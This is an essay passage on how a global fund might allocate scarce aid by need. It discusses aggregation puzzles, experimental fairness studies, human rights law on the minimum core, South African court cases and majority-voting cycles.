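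Mark Siebel proposed a different measure, which combines the overall satisfaction of needs with how equal people are in the proportion of their needs that is met. But two people can each have two-thirds of what they need while one lacks far more than the other. Somebody also has to decide how much each part of the measure counts, and Miller suspects the right answer varies with the situation. After a disaster, for instance, many people accept leaving the worst injured untreated to save more of the others. Miller concludes that no single formula captures justice according to need.

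In *Conclusion*, Kittel and Traub (2024) propose the Lexineed principle, which puts meeting recognised needs before all other principles of justice, such as rewarding merit. They intend it for prosperous societies whose members support one another. A country following it would feed both A and B before it rewarded anyone for hard work. The principle helps determine how much food the aid worker has, but it cannot decide between A and B, because both have recognised needs.

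### Whether many small needs can outweigh a grave one

Weighted priority runs into Crisp's problem of the headaches and the kidney transplant, in which enough small gains outweigh a grave need. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, illustrates the problem with two choices. In the first, a rescuer can save either one person from death or a larger number from paralysis. In the second, the larger group faces only a mild headache. Many people think the rescuer should save the larger group from paralysis if it is large enough, but should save the one person rather than prevent any number of headaches.

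Full aggregation treats both choices alike, by adding up everyone's claims and helping the side with the larger total. The main objection to it is that some number of headaches will outweigh a life. Defenders can partly answer this by distinguishing between choosing whom to save and choosing whom to harm. Someone who would relieve the headaches instead of saving the life can consistently hold that it would be wrong to kill a person for the same relief.

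They also have a good argument from intermediate cases. Suppose that saving ten people from a severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, and saving ten from a mild impairment outweighs saving one from a severe impairment. Then saving 100 people from a mild impairment outweighs saving ten from a severe one, which outweighs saving one from death. Anyone who accepts these steps but denies that any number of mild impairments can outweigh a death has to explain where the inference fails.

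One rule is to refuse to add up different people's claims. The rescuer compares people one at a time and helps whoever has the strongest claim, however many others have weaker ones. This stops a million headaches from outweighing one death, which is appealing because no single person suffers all million headaches. But the rule also means letting any number of people become paralysed to prevent a single death, which few people accept.

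Limited aggregation allows weaker claims to add up only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest claim against them. Mann (2026) calls this the relevance view and describes it as a middle ground between the other two. The American philosopher Frances Kamm argued for a version of it in her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which excludes some gains and losses from a decision because they are too small beside what others stand to lose. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gave the view its clearest form, a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin lists its steps:

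1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

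Under Voorhoeve's principle, paralysis is relevant to death, so enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death. The fourth step excludes headaches. The third step already contains a form of weighted priority, so the principle is in effect weighted priority with a filter for weak claims.

The filter can make choices depend on who else is present. Under the same assumptions, a rescuer who must choose between ten people facing severe impairment and 100 facing mild impairment should save the 100. If a dying person is then added as a third option, mild impairment is no longer relevant, and the rescuer should save the ten rather than the dying person or the 100. Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that attending to mild impairments while someone dies would disrespect that person, but attending to severe ones would not. Tomlin finds the existing replies to this kind of objection convincing.

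His own objection is that when a group's members have claims of different strengths, adding a dying person can make the group less worth saving. Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten others from severe impairment. It then learns that the larger group also includes a dying person, which seems to give it more reason to continue. But if claims count only when they are relevant to the strongest claim in either group, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments then outweigh the one death, so the crew should turn around.

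Comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side avoids this result but leads to another. Suppose that ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. One person facing mild impairment then joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. The newcomer's claim counts because it is compared with severe impairment, but the billion claims don't count because they are compared with death. Under this rule, the rescuer should therefore switch to saving the dying person and the newcomer. Tomlin tries two other versions, finds similar faults in both, and fears that no version can avoid them all.

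In *The relevance view*, Mann answers Tomlin by defending the version of limited aggregation that compares each claim with its competitors on the other side. Joe Horton has since argued that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". As Hart describes it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some versions let a losing group win after it gains fewer and weaker claims than its rival does, as in the case of the billion. Other versions let two losing groups win when they combine, even though the two winning groups also combine. Hart thinks limited aggregation can avoid the first result, which would be devastating, but not the second, which is tolerable.

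These puzzles matter less to a global fund than to the theory. A fund for basic needs can refuse applications for headache relief. Its hard cases involve harms such as stunted growth or lost schooling, where people disagree about whether the harm is close enough to death in severity to be weighed against it. Tomlin also argues that the relevance view doesn't apply to many decisions about health resources, since it was built for choices between saving all of one group and all of another. The fund often doesn't face that choice, because it can divide its money. A workable compromise for such a fund is to exclude trivial needs at the start and fully aggregate the serious ones, though this shares Crisp's difficulty of deciding where to put the threshold.

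### What people choose in experiments

Philosophers disagree about what is fair, so it is useful to know what other people think. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked young men and women to choose the most just of five ways to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for an invented "vitamin F". Jones got 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith got 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Other groups answered versions in which Smith's body extracted less and less of the vitamin.

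| Smith's vitamin per fruit | Respondents | Total vitamin if both get the same | Largest possible total | Chose the same for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 163 | 1,600 mg | 1,800 mg | 82% |
| 20 mg | 146 | 800 mg | 1,440 mg | 82% |
| 9.1 mg | 52 | 400 mg | 1,309 mg | 38% |

People accepted a large loss in total intake for the sake of equality, but only up to a point. When Smith's rate fell to 20 milligrams, equal intakes reduced the total to 44 per cent below the maximum, and support for them did not change. At 9.1 milligrams the loss was 69 per cent, and most respondents chose another division. Of that group, 27 per cent gave each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, and 17 per cent split both fruits equally. Only 12 per cent chose the largest total.

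People treat needs differently from wants, even when the numbers are the same. When the question was about tastes, Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and Smith up to 50 cents for either fruit. Only 28 per cent of 122 respondents chose the division that 82 per cent had chosen when the question was about vitamins, while 35 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. When Smith would pay only 20 cents, support for compensating him fell to 6 per cent of 102 respondents.

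Smith's case is easier than that of A, who absorbs food badly. Jones had no use for avocados, so Smith could have them all without depriving anyone, whereas every kilocalorie given to A is taken from B. The respondents also knew that more of the vitamin was always better, so they were equalising intakes rather than trying to meet a fixed need.

Miller reviews other research in which people balance need against other considerations. James Konow found that people put meeting needs first but will compromise on this for a large enough gain in efficiency. John Scott and Brian Bornstein found that people gave more weight to need after a flood than in normal times. Their subjects also wanted to give some extra medicine to people who had contributed more to a task, even when those people had no use for it and others were left without enough. In research on liver transplants, members of the public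 split fairly evenly over whether urgent patients with uncertain prospects should get scarce organs, while medical staff gave more weight to long-term survival. Xavier Cuadras-Morato and colleagues had people choose between dividing health care in proportional shares and leaving everyone with an equal remaining gap. Choices varied with the case but generally favoured equal gaps. Springhorn cites two further studies in which people preferred to maximise the average payoff once everyone had reached a minimum set by need.

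Bauer (2025), in *Hot Off The Press*, summarises a series of vignette studies, in which people read short descriptions of invented cases and judge them or divide goods. Participants treated fairness as a matter of degree, and when they knew how much someone needed, they judged that person's share against that need. When someone could not produce enough to cover their own needs, participants made up part of the shortfall by giving less to people who were better off. They also ranked kinds of need by moral priority, unlike Maslow's hierarchy, with survival first, followed by decency, belonging and autonomy.

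Miller gives two reasons for philosophers to take such findings seriously. First, a theory of justice is supposed to guide people, so it has to connect with beliefs they already hold or could come to hold. Second, philosophers are an unusual group, so what seems obvious to them may not seem so to others. In a 1999 American survey, 80 per cent of philosophers called themselves liberal, compared with 18 per cent of the public.

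But a majority can be wrong about justice. The subjects who gave medicine to people with no use for it are hard to defend, even if most people would agree with them. Miller himself suggests that people may rate fully satisfying a need so highly only because a threshold catches their attention. The subjects were also judging invented cases, and were neither hungry nor responsible for the result. The experiments are therefore best at showing which rules people would accept. They give good reason to doubt that strict priority or simply minimising total need would win wide support, but they cannot determine the weights for a fund whose recipients took no part in them.

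### When people are responsible for their own need

Suppose that A's gap is larger than B's because A sold part of last week's ration to buy cigarettes. Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, but that it is fair for people to bear the results of their own choices. On this view, A has a claim to compensation for the intestinal disease but not for what A sold. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that this is harsh because it abandons people who have been careless and treats disabled people differently depending on how they became disabled.

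The public seems to take a milder position than luck egalitarians. Miller reports that people generally prefer to help those who are not to blame for their need, for example when allocating organs for transplant. This preference is strongest when there is not enough for everyone. When resources are fairly plentiful, only political conservatives seem inclined to withhold help from people who caused their own need. Between friends, people may ignore responsibility altogether, and Miller notes one experiment in which it seemed to make little difference. In Bauer's vignettes, participants were less willing to make up a shortfall when the person was accountable for producing less or needing more.

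Even if responsibility matters in principle, a fund could rarely judge it fairly. A may have sold the ration to pay for a child's medicine, and the aid worker would have to investigate every household to find out. Children also bear the consequences of their parents' choices. These are strong reasons for a humanitarian fund to ignore whether people are responsible for their urgent needs, and to consider it, if at all, only when two adults' claims are otherwise equal and the facts are clear.

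### Lotteries between equal claims

Sometimes no rule favors one person over another. Suppose that C is in the same position as A, and that the 600 kilocalories come in a single pack that they cannot share. The equal-gaps rule would require leaving the pack unopened, because feeding either person creates an inequality. A coin toss is better because one person eats and both have the same chance of getting the pack.

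The fund faces this problem on a larger scale with its 100,000 rations for 300,000 people. If their needs are equal, it can give everyone a third of a ration or hold a lottery in which everyone has a one-in-three chance of a full one. Each person's expected amount of food is the same either way. Sharing is better if a third of a ration still does a third of the good, because nobody is left with nothing. A lottery is better for something like a course of antibiotics, where a third of the treatment may cure no one. A lottery also prevents officials from favouring their friends. A fund may randomise to be fair between equal claims, because it is unsure whose need is greater, or for both reasons.

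Lotteries are harder to justify when the groups differ in size. The American philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that a rescuer who can save either one person or five others could toss a coin, giving all six an equal chance of survival. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects principles that do not require saving the larger group, because they fail to give each person's claim the same moral force. A rescuer who tosses a fair coin would do the same if the larger group had three people instead of five.

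A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives stronger or more numerous claims better odds. If the odds were proportional to the need gaps, A would have a two-thirds chance of winning the food and B one-third. That gives B some hope, but one time in three all the food goes to the person who needs it less. Weighting does not solve the puzzles of limited aggregation either. Tomlin points out that if only relevant claims affected the odds, discovering a dying person among the 100 could shift the odds towards the other group, which he finds just as hard to accept as turning the lifeboat around. The fund's simplest defensible use of a lottery is as a last step, after it has compared people's needs and found no difference large enough to act on.

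## What human rights law puts first

Philosophers devised most of the allocation rules in the last section, and no government has promised to follow them. But governments have made promises about food, health and schooling in human rights treaties, and this law might already contain an order of priority that a global fund could adopt. The main treaty is the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR), made up of 18 independent experts, monitors it. The treaty had 172 member states in September 2024 (CESCR, 2025). The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

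The Committee reviews each state's record and publishes "general comments" on what the treaty means. These comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but courts and campaigners rely on them. The treaty covers scarcity in a single sentence, so most of the detail comes from the comments.

### What a state owes when money is short

Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires each state to take steps, alone and through international cooperation, "to the maximum of its available resources" towards achieving the full realisation of the rights "progressively". Lawyers call this progressive realisation, and it means a state may take years to build enough clinics. The companion treaty on civil and political rights makes no such allowance, so a state must stop torturing people immediately.

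However poor a state is, it has two immediate duties, to start acting and not to discriminate. CESCR's *General comment No. 3* (1990) explains that a state has to begin within a reasonably short time of joining the treaty, with steps that are "deliberate, concrete and targeted". The ban on discrimination covers race, sex, language, religion, political opinion, national or social origin and other status. A ministry may therefore leave a village without a clinic because the money has run out, but not because of the villagers' religion. The treaty makes one exception, which lets developing countries decide how far to guarantee economic rights to non-nationals, including migrants.

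States also face a presumption against cutting back rights that people already enjoy. General Comment 14, on the right to health, places the burden of proof on any government that does so deliberately (CESCR, 2000). A government that closed rural schools to pay for food after a failed harvest would have to show that it had carefully considered every alternative, that it was fully using its available resources, and that the closures were justified in light of all the Covenant's rights taken together. This protects a pupil who already has a school place, but it can also favour her over a hungrier child who has never received anything from the state. The government may still move money to the hungrier child, but it has to justify doing so, whereas it faces no such presumption if it leaves things as they are.

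The Committee reads a state's "available resources" to include more than this year's budget. The phrase also covers help from abroad and, since CESCR's *Tax policy and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2025), revenue that the state could raise but does not. The Committee criticised states that keep income and company taxes low despite high inequality, and warned that value added tax takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. It suggested that states rely more on direct taxes and consider a coordinated minimum tax on the very rich.

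Baker (2025), in *Taxation and Human Rights*, argues that the statement was drafted with limited transparency and that its one-size-fits-all approach neglects economic efficiency. He has a point about the detailed advice, because a poor country with few registered employers may find a sales tax much easier to collect than an income tax. But his criticism does not refute the main principle. A government that chooses not to tax people who could pay has a weak case for saying it cannot afford food for the hungry.

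Economists have tried to measure whether a country is doing as much as it can. The Social and Economic Rights Fulfilment Index, developed by Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Terra Lawson-Remer and Susan Randolph, compares each country with the best result any country has achieved at a similar income. To use invented figures, if the best performer at Malawi's income got 90 per cent of children through primary school and another country at that income managed 60 per cent, the second would have achieved about two-thirds of what was feasible. The comparison uses national income rather than the government's budget, so a state can't improve its score by taxing less. However, the best performer may have had advantages that others lack, such as peace or a compact territory.

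### Pleading poverty

General Comment 3 presumes that a state is failing in its duties if "any significant number of individuals" lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education. A state that says it cannot afford to meet these basic needs can rebut this presumption only by showing that it has made every effort to use all the resources at its disposal to meet these minimum duties as a matter of priority.

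Even if it succeeded, the state would still have to secure the widest possible enjoyment of the rights in the circumstances, keep track of who is going without and make plans to reach them. Even in a severe recession, it must protect vulnerable people through relatively cheap, targeted programmes. A government that had no money for hospitals would still be in breach if it kept no records of which districts had lost their clinics.

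In its 2007 statement *An evaluation of the obligation to take steps*, the Committee explained how it would judge such pleas in complaints from individuals. It would consider the country's level of development, the severity of the breach and competing demands such as a war or a natural disaster. It would also consider whether the state had looked for low-cost options and whether it had sought foreign help or turned it down. These criteria are more like an audit of effort than a formula for dividing a budget. They could help identify a government that bought fighter jets during a famine, but they would be much less useful for judging how a government split a small budget between food and clinics.

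### The minimum core and its unsettled force

The minimum core is the essential level of each right that a state must secure first. It resembles the thresholds philosophers use to limit strict priority, because claims below the line come before claims above it. A government may not build a university while many children have no primary school, unless it can show it is already doing everything possible for them.

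However, the core does little to settle how the fund should spend its 12 million dollars. It would rule out a project such as an opera house, but it includes all the proposed uses: food for displaced people in Sudan, basic clinics in Somalia and primary schooling in Malawi.

The Committee has also contradicted itself about how binding the core duties are. General Comment 3 lets a state cite a lack of resources for failing to meet them if it has made every effort to do so. A decade later, in General Comment 14, the Committee listed core health duties, including ensuring access to minimum essential food, basic shelter, safe water and essential drugs, and declared that no state could justify failing to meet them "under any circumstances whatsoever". It called these duties non-derogable, which normally means that a government cannot suspend them even in an emergency. Yet in the same paragraph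 it accepts that scarcity may make full compliance with the treaty impossible, and repeats the "every effort" test.

Applying the "every effort" test only to duties outside the core list could reconcile the two statements, but the results would be odd. General Comment 14 puts immunisation and care for mothers and children on a separate list of duties "of comparable priority", and the absolute rule does not mention that list. A poor state could then plead scarcity for failing to vaccinate children, but not for failing to supply every essential drug. The Committee repeated its absolute rule in a 2002 comment on water, but returned to the "every effort" test in a 2008 comment on social security.

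Supporters of the absolute version can argue that if a government could excuse mass hunger by proving that it was poor, nobody would have violated the hungry people's rights, and other countries might feel less pressure to help. But it seems pointless to condemn a government for not doing what it could not have done. The absolute version also removes a useful distinction between a state that spent everything it had on food and one that spent nothing, because both would be in breach. An absolute rule is reasonable for core duties that cost little, such as avoiding discrimination and adopting a national health plan, because even a very poor state can meet them. For food, water and drugs, the earlier version is easier to defend.

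Legal scholars disagree about whether the core has any settled content. *Conceptualising minimum core obligations under the right to health* lists open questions, such as whether the core is the same in every country and whether it guarantees specific goods or only reasonable efforts to provide them. Katharine Young, in *The Minimum Core of Economic and Social Rights* (2008), examined three ways of defining the core and found them all inadequate. The first defines it by what is essential to a right, but its supporters disagree about whether the standard is bare survival or a life with dignity. The second looks for the minimum on which states and experts already agree, which lets reluctant governments keep the core small. The third starts from duties instead of goods, but the resulting list grows long and the duties on it can conflict. Young suggested relying less on the core and more on benchmarks,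 indicators and clear standards for courts.

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, defended the idea of a minimum core in *Minimum Core Obligations* (2017), a report for the World Bank. He argued that people had given it too many meanings. In his account, the core consists of the duties that all states must meet fully and immediately, rather than over time. These duties need not protect the most valuable interests, and courts need not be able to enforce them. He also holds that nobody has a right to something that is impossible or too burdensome to provide, so the burden of providing something helps determine whether it belongs in the core.

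His definition answers Young's complaint that people use the term for different things. It answers the complaint about content less fully, because someone still has to work out which duties every state can meet immediately. If the list is limited to what the poorest states can do, it may fall well short of an adequate diet for everyone. It would then be a sound test of whether a government had broken the law, but would give little help in deciding which of two hungry groups the government should feed.

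### Whether some rights come before others

Officially, the core of one right does not outrank the core of another. At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, 171 states declared all human rights "indivisible and interdependent" and promised to treat them "on the same footing, and with the same emphasis". During the Cold War, Western governments had emphasised civil and political rights, while the Soviet bloc emphasised economic and social ones, and each side could use the rights it favoured to excuse its record on the others. A government that jails journalists can still claim that its people need food before a free press, but the equal status of all rights makes that excuse harder to accept.

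Equal status doesn't rule out funding some rights before others, however. A hospital can regard all its patients as equals and still treat a bleeding patient first. It is harder to say whether some rights should come first because of what they protect.

The American philosopher Henry Shue argued that they should. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he called a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. His argument has three steps:

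1. Everyone has a right to something.
2. Some other things are necessary for enjoying the first thing as a right, whatever it is.
3. Everyone therefore has a right to those other things as well.

Shue concluded that people have basic rights to physical security, certain liberties and subsistence. By subsistence he meant clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. When rights conflict, he argued, a society may sacrifice a non-basic right to secure a basic one, but not the reverse. He held this even though he accepted that education can enrich a life far more than merely not being assaulted does. On this view, the fund should pay for food in Sudan and simple clinics in Somalia before schools in Malawi.

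One objection is that hungry people do sometimes vote, worship and win lawsuits. Shue could reply that they do not enjoy these things as rights, because whoever controls the food can threaten to withhold it. A labourer who will starve without his employer's rations can vote only as long as the employer tolerates it. This persuasively explains why subsistence matters so much, but the same reasoning may count more rights as basic than Shue wanted. Basic schooling, for example, also helps to secure other rights, because people who cannot read are easier to cheat out of their land or their vote.

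James Nickel, another American philosopher, examined these connections in *Rethinking Indivisibility* (2008). He distinguished a right that is merely useful to another from one that is indispensable to it, and called two rights "indivisible" only when each is indispensable to the other. He found that relatively few pairs meet this standard. The strength of the connection also depends on how well a country implements the rights. A first-rate system of fair trials needs educated citizens, honest police and a free press, but a rudimentary one can work with much less. Poor countries with weak institutions can therefore make progress on some rights before others, and Nickel thought advocates of indivisibility had exaggerated what such countries must do all at once.

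Political rights may help secure the food that "bread first" puts ahead of them. Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because journalists report shortages and governments fear losing elections. If he is right, a government that suspended political rights to concentrate on food might end up with more hunger.

The treaty on civil and political rights lists rights that states may not suspend even in a public emergency. They include the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, freedom of thought, and the right not to be imprisoned for failing to fulfil a contract. Lawyers looking for a hierarchy of rights often turn to this list, but in 2001 the committee that monitors the treaty warned against treating it as a ranking. Some rights are on the list because no emergency could ever require a government to suspend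 them, and some very important rights, such as personal liberty, are missing. The list is therefore no guide to how much a fund should spend on food or schools.

Nickel's approach is the most useful of these for an allocator because it turns part of the dispute into a question of evidence. Researchers can study whether extra schooling in Malawi would do more for health and political freedom than extra food. But if two rights support each other to a similar degree, or the benefits go to different people, evidence about that support will not rank them.

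### Dialysis and shelter in South African courts

South Africa has gone further than most countries in asking judges to decide such questions. Its 1996 constitution gives everyone rights to housing, health care, food and water, and requires the state to realise them progressively "within its available resources". This wording is close to the Covenant's.

Thiagraj Soobramoney was an unemployed 41-year-old man with diabetes, heart disease and irreversible kidney failure. Regular dialysis would have prolonged his life, and he had paid for private treatment until his money ran out. He then applied to Addington Hospital, a state hospital in Durban with 20 dialysis machines and far more patients than it could treat. The hospital gave automatic access to patients with acute kidney failure that dialysis could cure. Patients with chronic failure qualified only if they were eligible for a kidney transplant,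 and they received dialysis while they waited for one. Soobramoney did not qualify because his heart and vascular disease made him ineligible for a transplant.

Soobramoney relied on the right to life and on a clause that forbids hospitals to refuse emergency treatment. The Constitutional Court ruled against him in November 1997, and he died shortly afterwards. It held that an emergency is a sudden catastrophe, such as an accident, and not a chronic illness requiring treatment several times a week. Otherwise, it reasoned, hospitals would have to treat terminal illnesses ahead of preventive care and of patients they could cure. The judges found the hospital's guidelines reasonable and saw no sign that staff had applied them unfairly. They added that courts should be slow to interfere with rational decisions that officials and doctors take in good faith. One judge, Albie Sachs, described rationing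 as "integral to, rather than incompatible with, a human rights approach to health care".

The hospital's rule directs treatment to the patients who benefit most, so it resembles the rules that favour people with high conversion rates. It also avoids the bottomless pit problem of strict priority. Critics of the judgment object that the court took the health budget as given. Under General Comment 3, a state that says it lacks money must show that it has tried to find it, and the judges asked for little proof. Closer scrutiny might not have won Soobramoney treatment, because lifelong dialysis for a patient with no prospect of recovery is hard to count as essential primary care, but it would have tested whether 20 machines was the right number.

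Irene Grootboom's case, three years later, ended differently. She was one of about 900 people, more than half of them children, who had left a waterlogged settlement near Cape Town and built shacks on private land. Officials evicted them and destroyed their homes, and they ended up on a sports field under plastic sheeting as the winter rains began. The government had a large low-cost housing programme, but it was meant to supply permanent homes over many years and had nothing for people with no shelter.

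In 2000, the Constitutional Court found the programme unreasonable for this reason. The judges held that a reasonable programme cannot ignore the people whose needs are most urgent, although a government does not have to provide everyone with a house on demand. They ordered the state to plan and fund relief for people in crisis, but left the size of the budget and the form of the relief to the government. Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

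Both judgments rest on the same test of reasonableness. Soobramoney lost because the hospital had considered patients like him and had a defensible rule for ranking them below others, while Grootboom won because the housing programme made no provision for people like her. Under this test, an allocator must consider the most desperate people and give reasons, but doesn't always have to serve them first. For a global fund, this would mean keeping some money for emergencies even if schools or clinics did more good per dollar.

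The court declined to use the minimum core in *Grootboom* because it lacked the information to define the core of a right to housing for people in such varied circumstances. It declined again in 2002, but ordered the government to make an anti-HIV drug for mothers and newborns more widely available. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, which weakened the government's claim that resources were scarce. In 2009, residents of Soweto asked for 50 litres of free water per person per day instead of about 25, and the court refused to set any quantity. These rulings support Young's view that the core is hard to apply. But without it, residents who need to know how much water the state owes them are promised only that its policy will be reasonable.

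### Duties to people in other countries

Domestic courts can compare a government's policy with its budget. The displaced family in Sudan needs money that is mostly in other countries, so it matters to a global fund whether those countries owe the family that money.

The Covenant provides some support for the view that a state's duties extend beyond its borders. Article 2(1) mentions "international assistance and co-operation", and unlike the treaty on civil and political rights, it does not limit a state's duties to people within its territory and jurisdiction. In General Comment 3, CESCR called cooperation for development an obligation of all states, especially those able to help. General Comment 14 says more specifically that states should facilitate access to essential health care in other countries where resources allow, contribute to disaster relief to the maximum of their capacities,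 and direct aid first to "the most vulnerable or marginalized groups". In its tax statement, the Committee added that states must not undermine other countries' ability to raise revenue, for example by operating tax havens.

The Maastricht Principles on extraterritorial obligations, adopted by a group of legal experts in 2011, expanded these duties. They hold a state responsible where it has effective control, where its acts or omissions have foreseeable effects on people's rights abroad, and where it can exercise decisive influence or take measures to realise those rights. States acting abroad should give priority to minimum essential levels of rights and to disadvantaged groups, and avoid weakening rights already realised. A country that cannot meet its people's needs must ask for help, and states in a position to help must consider the request in good faith. Under these principles, rich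 states' payments into a global fund would look more like meeting an obligation than giving charity.

Many of those states disagree. During negotiations in 2005 over a complaints procedure for the Covenant, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Portugal and the Czech Republic said that international assistance was an important moral duty, but that the treaty created no legal duty to give development aid and no legal entitlement to receive it. The Maastricht Principles were written by experts and do not bind states. In 2004 the International Court of Justice observed that the Covenant's rights are essentially territorial, but it also applied them to territory that a state controls outside its borders. That reasoning covers an occupying army but does not obviously cover a donor with no presence in the country.

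Duties not to cause harm abroad have a firmer basis than the duty to give. When a state blocks medicine shipments, it is clear which state acted and whom it harmed. But if 40 countries could each feed the same camp and none does, the Covenant contains no formula for dividing the cost among them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that a right to goods or services is incomplete until an institution assigns the corresponding duties to someone in particular. The UN's target that rich countries give 0.7 per cent of national income is the closest thing to such an assignment, but it is a political commitment, and Third World Economics (2026) reports that only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it.

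Development aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, to 174.3 billion dollars, according to preliminary official figures cited in *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move*, a statement from the DAC-CSO Reference Group, a civil society coalition. Forecasters expect a further drop of 5.8 per cent in 2026. If the presumption against going backwards applied across borders, as the Maastricht Principles hold, each donor would have to justify its cuts. In UN News' *World News in Brief* (2025), the UN's deputy human rights chief, Nada Al Nashif, warned that falling aid was undermining decades of progress on human rights. UN Geneva (2026) reports that another UN human rights official expressed concern about budgets shifting away from social assistance at the opening of the Committee's February 2026 session. Neither warning is a finding that a particular donor broke the law.

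Austria shows how such a finding might come about. In *Armut und Hunger* (2026), AG Globale Verantwortung, a group of Austrian aid organisations, drew attention to the report it had sent to the Committee. It also called on the Austrian government to support human rights abroad and keep its trade and farm policies from undermining its aid. The Committee was to examine Austria in early November 2026, for the first time since 2013, according to Amnesty International Österreich's *UN-Menschenrechtsprüfungen* (2026). Such a review produces recommendations, which no court enforces.

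### What a right adds to a need

A right, unlike a need, gives someone else a duty, and under human rights law that duty falls first on the government of the country where the person lives. If a clinic in Somalia closes, patients can demand an explanation from their own government even if foreign donors paid for the clinic. Having a claim against the government helps little when it has collapsed or is itself causing people's hunger. In those cases the duties of other states matter most, but these are disputed.

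A right should also come with a remedy. Since 2013, people in countries that have accepted an optional protocol have been able to complain to the Committee, but in practice the procedure is narrow. UN Geneva (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Committee decided 48 complaints, found violations in three housing cases and discontinued 42 others. UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026) reports that a year later all 42 complaints concerned housing in Spain or Italy, and only two reached a decision on the merits. In June 2025, the Committee's chair regretted that ratifications had stagnated and that very few states allowed the Committee to open inquiries (CESCR, 2025).

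By February 2026, 21 states had never submitted a first report, and the Committee could not confirm the dates of its next session because of the UN's financial crisis. At its session that month, it held only an "initial reflection" on artificial intelligence. Under its existing rules, however, the state has a duty not to discriminate, so a ministry could not excuse a biased list of aid recipients by saying that an AI model had produced it. A later section covers rights of appeal against such decisions.

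Rights also limit which trade-offs an allocator can make. A fund that only maximised welfare might abandon a minority because their language made them expensive to serve. The ban on discrimination prevents the fund from excluding them for their language, although it leaves room for argument about how much extra the fund must spend to reach them. The minimum core prevents a state from letting people starve to give many others slightly better universities. These limits work well when an allocator must choose between basic claims and lesser ones, but give little help when every claim is basic.

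Suppose a relief agency must divide food between two camps, and the minimum is 2,000 kilocalories per person per day. The 50,000 people in the north camp have only 600 each, and the 200,000 people in the south camp have 1,600 each. The agency can supply 80 million kilocalories a day, but closing all the gaps would take 150 million. Everyone is below the minimum core for food and absorbs food equally well.

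| Rule | Daily food per person, north | Daily food per person, south | People who reach the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring as many people as possible to the minimum | 600 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Bring the north camp to the minimum, then as many others as possible | 2,000 | 2,000 for 25,000 people, 1,600 for the rest | 75,000 |
| Strict priority for the largest need gap | 1,720 | 1,720 | None |

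An official who tried to minimise the number of people below the core would send everything to the south camp and let people starve in the north. Strict priority would produce the least severe hunger but leave all 250,000 people below the line. The Committee does not say in its comments which result is better. Its demand for the "widest possible enjoyment" of rights could support minimising the number of people below the core, while its priority for the most vulnerable favours the north camp. Strict priority is much the easiest division to defend here, but the reasons for it rest on the severity of hunger, not on the legal line.

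The law gives even less guidance on choosing between different rights, because the rights to food, health and education each have a core and the Vienna Declaration forbids ranking one right above another in status. The Committee does set a condition for how a state makes the choice. General Comment 14 lists among the core duties a national health plan produced through a "participatory and transparent process". People therefore have a claim to help set the priorities that affect them, but the Covenant has no method for combining their views when they disagree.

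## Why individual rankings do not add up to one shared ranking

The simplest way to let people set priorities is to ask them to rank the options and then follow the majority. Suppose a district has three groups of equal size, and the fund can afford one project there. The first group ranks water first, then clinics, then schools. The second ranks clinics first, then schools, then water. The third ranks schools first, then water, then clinics.

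| Vote | Groups that prefer the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water against clinics | First and third | Water wins |
| Clinics against schools | First and second | Clinics win |
| Schools against water | Second and third | Schools win |

Each group has a clear ranking, but every option loses to another in a majority vote, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. The French mathematician Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. It gives whoever sets the order of the votes great power over the result. If the district votes on water and clinics first and then puts the winner against schools, schools win. If it starts with clinics and schools, water wins, and if it starts with schools and water, clinics win.

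On some questions, majority voting does not produce cycles. Suppose the district is deciding how much of its budget to hold back for emergencies, and everyone likes an amount less the further it is from their own favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Christian List and colleagues found evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's rankings closer to this pattern. But water, clinics and schools have no natural order from least to most, as budget amounts do.

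Majority votes on how to divide money are especially prone to cycles. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, observed that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people care only about their own shares. Suppose three districts must divide 12 million dollars by majority vote. The first and second can outvote the third and take 6 million each. The third can then offer the first 7 million and keep 5 million, which leaves the second with nothing. The second responds by offering the third 7 million and keeping 5 million. The first, now with nothing, proposes returning to the original split, and the second agrees because it gains 1 million. Any division can be outvoted, because some pair of districts can always gain by taking money from the other one.

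### Arrow's impossibility theorem

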